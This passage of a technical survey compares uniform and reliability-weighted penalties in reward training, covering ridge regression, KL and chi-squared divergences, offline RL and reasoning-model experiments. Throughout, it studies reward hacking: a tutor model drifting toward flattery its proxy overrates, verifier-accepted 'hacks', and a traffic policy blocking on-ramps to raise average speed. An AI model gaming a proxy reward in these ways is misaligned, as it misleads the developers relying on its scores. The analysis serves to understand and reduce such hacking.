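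*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* derives the same two moves for language models. It treats each response's estimated reward as the true reward $r^\star$ plus independent Gaussian noise, and asks how likely the trained model is to end up worse than the reference. For the uniform and the weighted move, the probabilities are

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|r^\star\|^2}{\sqrt{r^{\star\top}\Sigma\, r^\star}}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{r^{\star\top}\Sigma^{-1}r^\star}\right),$$

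where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio of the two arguments is the fraction from the risk budget. With true rewards of $(1,1)$ and variances of 1 and 100, the chance of ending up worse is 42% for the uniform move and 16% for the weighted one.

In a simulated choice among three responses, the worst one has by far the noisiest estimate. Training that ignores the noise does worse than a random choice in 39% of runs, compared with 0.15% for training that allows for it. In a larger simulation, the uniform method's results varied 16 times as much as the weighted method's when the error variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only 1.5 times as much when they ranged from 3 to 10. Some of the weighted method's lower variation comes from moving less, since its model in this comparison could not go further than the uniform one in any direction. The uniform method may still achieve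 higher reward when the reward estimates happen to be close to the truth.

### One penalty per direction in ridge regression

Statisticians met a version of this problem more than fifty years ago. In linear regression, the usual least-squares estimates can be wildly wrong when the explanatory variables overlap so much that the data hardly separate their effects. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed adding a small positive number $k$ to the diagonal of the matrix that the method inverts. This is equivalent to an L2 penalty on the coefficients. After a rotation to axes along which the effects separate, it multiplies the estimate on axis $i$ by

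$$\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_i+k},$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how much the data vary along that axis. In the tutor example, $h/(h+\lambda)$ played the same role.

Their paper also contains a general form, now known as generalized ridge regression, with a separate penalty $k_i$ for each axis. If $\alpha_i$ is the true coefficient and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, the expected squared error on axis $i$ is

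$$\frac{\sigma^2\ell_i+k_i^2\alpha_i^2}{(\ell_i+k_i)^2}.$$

The $\sigma^2$ term is the error from noise, which the penalty reduces, and the $\alpha_i^2$ term is the error from shrinking a real effect. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best penalty, $k_i=\sigma^2/\alpha_i^2$, which is smaller for larger effects.

For example, let two axes have $\ell=1$, noise variance 1 and true coefficients of 3 and 0.1. Their ideal penalties are 0.11 and 100. The total expected error is 2.00 without a penalty, 1.64 with the best single penalty and 0.91 with separate ones. The best single penalty is 0.22, the harmonic mean of the two ideals, which is close to the smaller one. This penalty is nearly right for the large effect but leaves a lot of noise in the small one, where the error is 0.67 instead of 0.01. The tutor's best single penalty, by contrast, mostly gave up real gains. *A semi-automatic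 method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) applies the same principle in practice, using the harmonic mean of the ideal penalties over the first few principal components, the axes along which the data vary most.

The ideal penalty $\sigma^2/\alpha_i^2$ does not depend on $\ell_i$. Poor data coverage therefore doesn't justify a separate penalty in regression, because a single $k$ already shrinks the poorly covered axes more. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, found a similar result for problems with more coefficients than observations. If the penalty and the data share the same axes, the best weight for each axis is the inverse of the typical squared size of its true coefficient. These weights don't depend on the noise level or the data's variation, as long as the statistician also tunes the overall strength.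 The typical squared sizes are hard to estimate. If they are unrelated to the data's variation along each axis, uniform weights are the best choice based on that variation alone.

Reward training has no such automatic discount. A slope that a reward model learned from three comparisons can influence the language model as strongly as an equal slope learned from three thousand. This is why error variance appears in the risk-budget weights but drops out of the regression weights. It also makes the case for weighting somewhat stronger in reward training than in the field where weighting was invented.

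Separate penalties for each axis have also long been hard to use in regression. Hoerl and Kennard derived the ideal penalty $k_i$ for each axis but still advised using one $k$ for all of them, "based on experience". The ideal values depend on the unknown coefficients, and plugging in estimates makes the penalties too small, because noise inflates the estimated squares. Hoerl and Kennard suggested shrinking the estimates, recomputing the penalties and repeating until the result settles. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes a rule that replaces the unknown coefficient sizes with noisy measurements and sets an infinite penalty wherever the squared measurement doesn't exceed the noise variance. This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes any real effect too small to stand out from it.

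Setting a separate penalty for each direction by trial and error is impractical. *EM algorithm for generalized Ridge regression with spatial covariates* (2022) notes that methods which tune penalties by goodness of fit face a combinatorial explosion when there is more than one penalty to set. Ten candidate values for each of twenty directions make $10^{20}$ combinations, and testing one combination in reward training can require a new run.

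*Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression* raises a more basic objection. Statisticians often describe a ridge penalty as the result of limiting the size of the coefficients. But if each coefficient had its own fixed size, the data would determine only its sign, so separate penalties cannot have come from separate limits of that kind. This undermines a popular justification for generalized ridge regression, but it doesn't affect the error formula above, which holds for any fixed penalties, however the statistician chose them.

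### Correlated errors and rotated axes

Both derivations are simplest when errors in different directions are independent. Real errors often share a cause, and then dividing each slope by the variance of its own error can be worse than using an equal penalty.

Suppose three directions have equal expected slopes, and a flaw in the labelling has an unknown effect $e$. It adds $2e$ to the proxy's slope in the first direction and subtracts $e$ in each of the other two. The variances are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, so weighting by variance alone moves the model four times as far in each of the two apparently reliable directions as in the first. The errors then add up to $-1.5e$ for every 2.25 units of expected gain. A uniform penalty moves the model equally in all three directions, so the error is $2e-e-e=0$ and the flaw creates no risk. This cancellation can be found from the full matrix $\Sigma$,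 but not from the variances alone.

Errors can also be concentrated in combinations of features that nobody has named. For example, a proxy might measure clarity and warmth accurately when they rise together, with an error variance of 1, but poorly when one rises as the other falls, with a variance of 100. The error variance for each feature alone is 50.5, so a developer who checks the features one at a time finds them equally reliable and penalizes them equally. If all the expected gain comes from clarity, the resulting move achieves 20% of the gain possible at the same risk. The best move raises warmth almost as much as clarity, because the proxy is accurate about that combination.

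A full penalty matrix could handle both cases. The paper on spatial covariates uses one for regression, replacing the sum of squared coefficients with $\beta^\top\Delta\,\beta$, where $\beta$ holds the coefficients and $\Delta$ can link any pair of them. For a model with a billion weights, such a matrix has about $5\times10^{17}$ distinct entries, so any workable method must use a small number of directions or a coarse approximation. It keeps the advantage of weighting only if those directions roughly match the real errors.

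Training adds a complication of its own, because a language model can't always move in one direction without moving in another. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training on the verdicts of a program that accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They write $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ for the changes in the weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. If $q$ is the share of hacks among accepted responses, that share grows exactly when

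$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2>0 .$$

The squared term is never negative, because hacks earn reward and training therefore reinforces them in proportion to how common they are. The other term is positive when the update that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. When it is strong, a lighter penalty on a domain where the proxy appears accurate allows more hacks along with more correct answers. Leakage can also be negative, in which case progress on correct answers limits hacks.

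### Large moves

A slope describes only a short step, and the proxy's errors among the highest-scoring responses may look nothing like its errors near the reference.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy as true utility plus an error and shows that what a KL penalty can guarantee depends on how common extreme errors are among the reference model's responses. If they are much more common than under a bell curve (a "heavy tail"), some models can score arbitrarily well on the proxy despite the penalty, while their true utility stays about the same as the reference model's. A covariance matrix is a poor guide to such errors because variance is a weak measure of rare extremes and may be infinite.

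The same paper proves that if extreme errors are rare enough and unrelated to true utility, the best model under a KL penalty improves on the reference, and the improvement can be made arbitrarily large. A developer can then weaken the single penalty in every direction and still get a better model than the reference, so using one strength no longer forces a damaging compromise. Few developers could rely on this exception. In the tutor's case, the false reward for praise is related to true utility, because absurd praise makes the answers worse.

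The path that training takes also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference model with the current one during training. In theory, $k$ rounds at strength $\beta$ lead to the same optimum as one round at $\beta/k$, because each round multiplies the probabilities by a factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. In the experiments, the proxy reward matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with the lower $\beta$. Both derivations compare only the endpoints of training, so they cannot represent this difference. Developers may be able to recover some of the reward lost to a uniform penalty without estimating reliability.

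### Steep directions lose less

A quadratic penalty removes a larger share of the available gain in directions with lower curvature. In a direction with curvature $h$, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ removes the fraction $(\lambda/(h+\lambda))^2$. At the tutor's best single penalty of 1.34, this is 1.4% for a curvature of 10, 33% for a curvature of 1, and 87% for a curvature of 0.1.

High curvature in an accurate direction can shrink the problem considerably. Suppose correctness in the tutor example has a curvature of 10, with its optimum moved closer so that the available gain is still 2.0. The best single penalty rises to 2.67, but the total loss falls from 0.93 to 0.16. The KL penalty behaves similarly. If a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000, so the penalty barely limits the improvement.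 If a better explanation scores only 0.05 points more, training multiplies its odds by 1.65. The forgone gain is therefore concentrated in directions where the proxy is accurate but gives little reward for improvement.

In ridge regression this pattern is helpful, because a large $\ell_i$ means the data measure the effect well. In a proxy reward, steepness doesn't indicate accuracy. The tutor's score rose steeply with praise, so a uniform penalty would restrain that error less than it would restrain a small, genuine improvement in the explanations.

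### Where the weights would have to come from

The hardest requirement is knowing where the proxy is accurate, which can't be learned from the proxy itself. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose a program accepts two kinds of response, but only one kind is correct. The prompts, responses, verdicts and weights recorded during training are the same whichever kind is correct. An update that makes the first kind rarer and preserves the second reduces hacking if the second kind is correct, but makes correct responses rarer if the first kind is. So no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct responses. They explicitly apply the result to regularization, since a penalty uses only the model and the program's verdicts.

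Their standard is strict because it requires a guarantee under every assignment of correctness that fits the verdicts. A developer who reasonably believes, for instance, that an answer printing the test cases' expected outputs is probably a hack can do better than chance without a guarantee. But that belief is already information from outside the proxy. Moya and colleagues get their outside information from audits that reveal whether some of the accepted responses are correct. They show that a correction based on these audits can make hacks rarer and correct responses more common at the same time, if it is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward.

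## What a penalty against a reference model treats as equal

Training with a KL penalty uses the reference model's probability for each response as well as the proxy's score. If those probabilities indicate where the proxy is accurate, the penalty may already provide some of the effect of reliability weighting. The algebra for the arithmetic tutor left this out because it used an L2 penalty, which is the same for a step of a given length in any direction.

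### The price of a small shift

Let $\delta(y)$ be the change in the probability of response $y$. The changes add up to zero, and expanding the logarithm in the KL divergence to second order gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\approx\;\frac12\sum_y\frac{\delta(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

A KL penalty isn't uniform in the way an L2 penalty is, because dividing by the reference probability gives the same absolute shift a larger penalty when the responses are rare. Moving one percentage point of probability between two responses that start at 45% each gives a penalty of about 0.0002, while the same move between two responses that start at 5% each gives 0.002, nine times as much.

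It is uniform in another sense. With this approximation, the best shift is

$$\delta(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average proxy reward under the reference model. The percentage change in a response's probability depends only on its score and on $\beta$. The exact optimum follows a similar rule at any distance, so the penalty sets a single exchange rate between reward and log-probability, however accurate the reward is.

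### A good and a spurious response with the same score

Suppose the tutor can answer a question in three ways. The reference model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.90, a clear answer with probability 0.05 and a flattering answer with probability 0.05. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and 1, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

| Model | Ordinary | Clear | Flattering | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
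|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Same, with flattery held at 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The clear and flattering answers start at the same probability and have the same score, so at every $\beta$ their probabilities rise together and their true rewards cancel. If the developer could hold the flattering answer at 0.05, the clear one would reach 0.28 at $\beta=0.5$, for a true gain of 0.23 and a smaller divergence than under the ordinary KL penalty. At $\beta=0.1$ the true gain would be 0.90, while the ordinary penalty would still produce no true gain.

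*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves a general version of this for programs that mark each response right or wrong. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to the accepted responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's relative probabilities of good and spurious responses among those accepted. If the flattering answer had started at 0.01 and the ordinary one at 0.94, training at $\beta=0.5$ would have produced a true gain of 0.17. Swapping the starting probabilities of the clear and flattering answers would have turned that gain into a loss of 0.17.

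### Distance as a measure of missing data

There is good reason to penalize responses more heavily when they are rare under the reference model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes training a language model with a reward model built from human judgements of summaries. It uses a KL term both to keep the language model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those used to train the reward model.

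A simple calculation shows how strong this second reason can be. Suppose people label $n$ responses sampled from the reference model, each label has noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the developer estimates each response's reward separately. Response $y$ then receives about $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ labels, so its estimated reward has variance $\sigma^2/(n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. The variance of the gain from a shift $\delta$ is

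$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_y\frac{\delta(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\;\approx\;\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For small moves, the KL penalty is thus proportional to the risk and selects the same move as the risk-budget calculation. Under these assumptions, the penalty is already weighted by reliability, and the developer doesn't need to estimate any weights.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that also holds for large moves and for reward models that generalise between responses. If prompts come from the same distribution in both stages, the error in the trained model's average reward is at most

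$$\sqrt{\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}\;\times\;\text{(root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution)}.$$

The square root equals 1 at the reference model and grows as the trained model favours responses that were rare in the reward model's data. In the three-answer example, the bound at $\beta=0.5$ is 0.69 and the actual error is 0.45. Holding the flattering answer at 0.05 lowers the actual error to 0.10 but the bound only to 0.65. The bound depends on how far the model has moved and hardly on whether it moved toward the error.

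The argument also requires that the reference model produced the data. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) proves that an algorithm can learn from such data without a separate assumption about what the data cover. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) allows data from another system, but has to assume that the data cover the behaviour of the best penalised model. Tang and colleagues note that developers often collect preferences over responses from a mixture of models, so a response that is rare under the reference model may still have many labels.

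Even when missing data is the main problem, a stronger penalty may not be the best remedy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the language model changes, and measures divergence from the previous round's model. Tuning $\beta$ raised the gold score of ordinary training, but even at the best setting that score was lower than this method's, both at its peak and at the same divergence.

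### Fluency, diversity and stability

Other benefits of a KL penalty depend little on how much data the reward model has seen. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) credits the penalty with keeping the model from drifting into unnatural language that the reward model scores highly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that a language model needs diversity and fidelity as well as reward. For instance, a model that only maximises a safety reward would tend to refuse every question.

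These benefits would justify some penalty even if the proxy were perfect. Suppose a program accepts a hundred different correct proofs. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same proof gets the same score as a model that gives all hundred. Dymetman's result shows that a light KL penalty favours keeping the reference model's variety. A developer who removed the penalty wherever the proxy was accurate would also lose this protection of variety.

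In practice the protection is weaker. Dymetman also compares two models that cannot represent the ideal optimum exactly, on a problem where three of five answers are correct. One is correct 93% of the time with nearly the ideal variety, while the other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, the less varied model scores better on the objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that models trained with a KL penalty still collapse onto one kind of high-reward answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

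A penalty can also make training less stable if the reference model's distribution over actions is too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment with a reference whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. The researchers kept that average fixed and reduced the variation around it. As the variation approached zero, the KL term and the size of the training updates exploded, and performance fell or stopped improving.

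The penalty also protects fluency only partly. For a single sampled response, it is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which depends on how much more likely the response has become, not on how unusual it is. A garbled answer whose probability hasn't changed gets no penalty, and one that has become less likely gets a bonus. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, point out that a reward model may overrate such answers because it was trained on few like them. They therefore propose penalizing the reward's uncertainty separately.

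### The penalty as insurance against reward errors

A KL penalty also has an exact interpretation as protection against a wrong reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an opponent who can change the rewards after seeing the model. The opponent lowers the reward of each response by $\Delta(y)$, where a negative $\Delta(y)$ raises it, subject to

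$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\Delta(y)/\beta\big)\le 1 .$$

The worst change within this limit is $\Delta(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. Its average under the trained model is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Maximising the proxy reward minus the KL penalty is therefore the same as maximising the reward that remains after the opponent's worst change.

At $\beta=0.5$ in the three-answer example, the opponent lowers the rewards of the clear and flattering answers by 0.75 and raises the ordinary answer's reward by 0.25. Every answer then has a reward of 0.25, so the model would gain nothing by switching between them. Its average true reward is at least 0.25 as long as the proxy's actual error satisfies the opponent's constraint.

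No single term in the constraint's sum can exceed 1, so the largest overestimate the penalty can cover for a response $y$ is $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. At $\beta=0.5$ this is 0.05 for a response with reference probability 0.90, 1.5 for one at 0.05 and 6.9 for one at $10^{-6}$. The penalty therefore covers larger overestimates on rarer responses, which fits the data-coverage argument. It covers overestimates only when there are underestimates elsewhere, because the constraint rules out any error that raises the proxy's average score under the reference model.

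The tutor's proxy fails both conditions. It overrates the flattering answer by 2, more than the limit of 1.5, and it underrates no answer. A stronger penalty raises the limit but doesn't create any underestimates, so the error stays outside the constraint at every $\beta$. A developer can still get a guarantee by adding a constant to all the true rewards, which doesn't change which answers training favors. At $\beta=0.5$, however, this guarantees only a true reward of at least −0.40, which is worse than the reference model's 0.

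Brekelmans and colleagues find that a stronger penalty protects against a larger set of errors but lowers the value of the penalised objective. In the tutor's case, part of that reduction comes from protecting against errors in arithmetic, which a program has already checked.

### Rare but checkable, common but misjudged

The data-coverage defence works well when the responses the proxy scores inaccurately are the rare ones. But some rare responses are easy to check, and the proxy persistently scores some common ones inaccurately.

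Suppose the reference model solves a problem by an unusual but correct method in 0.1% of its answers, and a program that checks the answers scores this method one point higher than the model's failed attempts. On another prompt, half of the answers open with praise, for which the reward model wrongly adds a point. At $\beta=0.2$, training multiplies the odds of each by about 148. The correct method rises from 0.1% to 13%, while the praise rises from 50% to more than 99%. The penalty therefore limits the reliably rewarded method far more than the wrongly rewarded praise. *SAGE* (2026) likewise argues that, in training on program-checked answers, a KL penalty systematically neglects rare correct solutions that might represent different reasoning strategies.

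More labels would not necessarily correct the praise, since the labellers liked it. The variance calculation assumed that errors average out as labels accumulate. When labellers share a bias, a high reference probability is not evidence of accuracy.

### Large moves and the chi-squared divergence

The KL divergence tracks missing data well only near the reference model. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but the multiplier in Tang and colleagues' bound rises from 1 to 10. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that limiting this divergence doesn't by itself limit the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

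Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\sum_y\frac{\delta(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

The chi-squared divergence applies the local form of the KL divergence at every distance. Unlike the KL divergence, it measures how well a reward model's accuracy on reference responses carries over to the trained model. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$. Adding a chi-squared penalty limits the factor to roughly $1+R/\beta$. If $R/\beta$ is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

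Huang and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any model whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other responses badly. They also construct a case in which the usual KL-based method cannot get comparable results with any single $\beta$, because each value either allows overoptimisation or makes the method too conservative.

How much the extra protection matters depends on how extreme the proxy's errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found that the errors of the reward models it tested were consistent with light tails, and a KL penalty can still work well when tails are light. It warns that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

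The steeper penalty loses more of the gain from a rare response that the proxy scores correctly. In the example with the unusual method and the praise, the correct method would reach only about 0.45% under the combined penalty at $\beta=0.2$, compared with 13% under the KL penalty alone, while the praise would still reach 96%. The combined penalty also doesn't help with the clear and flattering answers. They have the same reference probability and the same score, so any penalty that depends only on the two models' probabilities must treat them alike.

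### Correlated proxies

A proxy may also get worse away from the reference for reasons other than a lack of data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies rewards that designers wrote by hand, often with ordinary behaviour in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A system that maximised average speed learned to block motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved faster while the cars on the ramps stood still, and more measurements of speed would not have corrected this.

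Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by its correlation $c>0$ with the true reward under a base model, their term for the reference. Let $\tilde G$ and $G$ be the improvements in proxy and true reward over that model, each divided by the reward's standard deviation there. They prove that

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1c\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence without the factor of one half. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. The bound also suggests a penalty strength proportional to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is lighter for a more accurate proxy and zero for a perfect one.

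This sets the penalty by the proxy's accuracy but uses a single number for the whole proxy. In the three-answer example, the correlation under the reference model is zero because the correct score for clarity and the wrong score for flattery cancel out. By this definition, the score would not count as a proxy, although it is exactly right for 95% of the reference model's answers.

The paper also changes what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. An *occupancy* penalty compares how often the two systems reach each situation and act in a given way there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A system could give slightly less insulin at each step, stay close to the base model's actions, and still end up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned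 the strength of each penalty separately and report these median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
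| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy mattered much more for glucose and pandemic policy than switching from KL to chi-squared. A further variant, which compared only the situations reached, gave the best pandemic result, −10.24, but achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The penalty prevented some of the remaining improvement, and some was never available from a proxy that left out the political cost of decisions.

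For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy. In the language-model experiment, the gold reward was 16.37 for the base model, 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.94 with chi-squared and 9.16 with no penalty. The results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs, so the advantage of chi-squared is small, but the reward was far higher with either penalty than with none. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and occupancy to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

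### Uneven coverage in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of behaviour, offers a direct test of using one penalty strength everywhere. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies records in which behaviour varies more in some situations than in others. For example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them bad. A system should copy the drivers closely at the light and choose more freely when merging.

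One experiment used a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. The recorded behaviour nearly always moved toward the goal in the hallways, since a wrong step there hits a wall, but it wandered in the rooms. Two standard methods that penalize departures from the recorded behaviour failed even with their best settings, because they copied the wandering and got stuck in the rooms. With weaker penalties, they hit the walls in the hallways.

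Singh and colleagues also prove that a single penalty strength achieves less when the divergence from the recorded behaviour varies widely between situations, after allowing for how often the data include each one. Guaranteeing safety then requires a strong penalty, which limits the improvement over the recorded behaviour even if the developer picks the best possible strength.

Changing the divergence would not remove this problem. Conservative Q-learning, one of the failing methods, lowers each action's estimated value by a constant times $\pi/\pi_{\text{data}}-1$, where $\pi$ is the learned behaviour and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the recorded behaviour. The average of this term under the learned behaviour is the chi-squared divergence in the form Laidlaw and colleagues use. So no single penalty strength works in the maze, even with the steeper penalty.

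Singh and colleagues' alternative, ReDS, trains an extra model to find actions that are common in the data but have low estimated value, and lowers those estimates further. The system can then concentrate on the good recorded actions without a heavy penalty, but actions outside the data still incur one. ReDS solved the maze in 80% of attempts.

In larger navigation tasks with uneven randomness in the recorded behaviour, ReDS scored 73 on the medium maze and 53 on the large one, compared with 55 and 42 for conservative Q-learning. When the recorded behaviour instead favoured particular routes in different areas, which made the data only about half as uneven by the paper's measure, ReDS scored 74 on the medium maze and 45 on the large one, compared with 73 and 50 for conservative Q-learning. On a standard set of movement tasks with more even data, the researchers describe ReDS's results as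 similar to existing methods' results, which suggests that a single penalty strength works reasonably well there.

These tasks vary the data's coverage but keep the recorded rewards correct. ReDS loosens the penalty by using its own value estimates to tell good recorded actions from bad ones. If it learned from a proxy that overrated a common action, as the tutor's reward model overrated praise, its estimates would provide no basis for lowering that action's value.

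## What training experiments show about the cost

Most experiments with language models use one kind of reward throughout and vary the penalty strength. When that reward is accurate, there is little reward hacking to prevent, so a lower score with the penalty suggests that the penalty prevented some improvement. The same comparison measures how much the penalty protects against hacking when the reward is poor.

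### Problems with checkable answers

The most accurate rewards in common use come from programs that check answers to mathematics and coding problems. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training a reasoning model directly from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It compares two ways of applying the KL penalty to a 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting it from the reward and adding it to the loss that training minimises, with using no penalty. The model trained without the penalty had the best average benchmark score and the most stable training, and its responses grew longer.

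The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one stage with a KL penalty of strength $\beta=0.001$, then continuing from that point both at $\beta=0.001$ and at $\beta=0$. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the model back so strongly that its KL divergence from the reference soon fell toward zero. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, the penalised model's score levelled off on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The Skywork developers then dropped the penalty.

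Zhang and colleagues list four more projects that left out the penalty and still got strong results: DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo. Two others, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept it and also reported large improvements. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model, DAPO and SRPO each reached 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's run. This is weak evidence against the penalty, because DAPO also changed how training limits each update, which problems it uses and how it averages the loss, and the 3-point gap is smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem on this test is worth.

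In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the same 8,523 mathematics problems with and without a penalty. The penalised runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The other runs used a version of DAPO, which drops the penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

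| Starting model | Before training | GRPO, $\beta=0.001$ | DAPO, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.9 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.2 | 48.7 | 53.9 |

All three models scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher without the penalty, although the other change in DAPO may explain part of this. The scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect any collapse later in training.

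A cleaner comparison found a much smaller difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics, then repeated the training without the penalty ($\beta=0$). Average accuracy on five tests rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. If the 0.6-point gap is real, the penalty reduced the improvement by about 5%. But accuracy on AIME problems was higher with the penalty, and removing the penalty lowered accuracy under the paper's own training method, so the true reduction could easily be zero.

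### How a very small penalty can slow training

None of these penalties should noticeably reduce capability, according to the formula for the optimum. At $\beta=0.001$, a one-point advantage for correct answers multiplies their odds by $e^{1000}$. If the reference model solves a problem in half of its attempts, the closest model that always solves it has a KL divergence of $\log 2\approx0.69$ from the reference model. The penalty is then 0.0007 points, and the gain is half a point. For a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, the penalty is only 0.007 points.

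Real training takes a less direct route than this, because each update also shifts the probabilities of many tokens unrelated to the answer. The divergence adds up over the whole response. An average of 0.05 per token over 8,000 tokens comes to 400, which is a penalty of 0.4 points at $\beta=0.001$. The Skywork result may therefore reflect the penalty on these incidental changes more than the penalty on the changes needed to get answers right.

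The penalty also acts on problems where the reward has no effect. When the responses in a GRPO group are all correct or all wrong, each one's reward equals the group average, so the reward produces no update, but the penalty still pulls the model toward the reference. Zhang and colleagues report that the DAPO and Skywork developers filter out such groups, partly because these groups can add to the KL loss and make training less stable.

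The usual estimate of the penalty causes a further problem. For one sampled token, let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be the ratio of its probabilities under the reference and trained models. Many developers use the K3 estimator,

$$k_3=u-\log u-1 .$$

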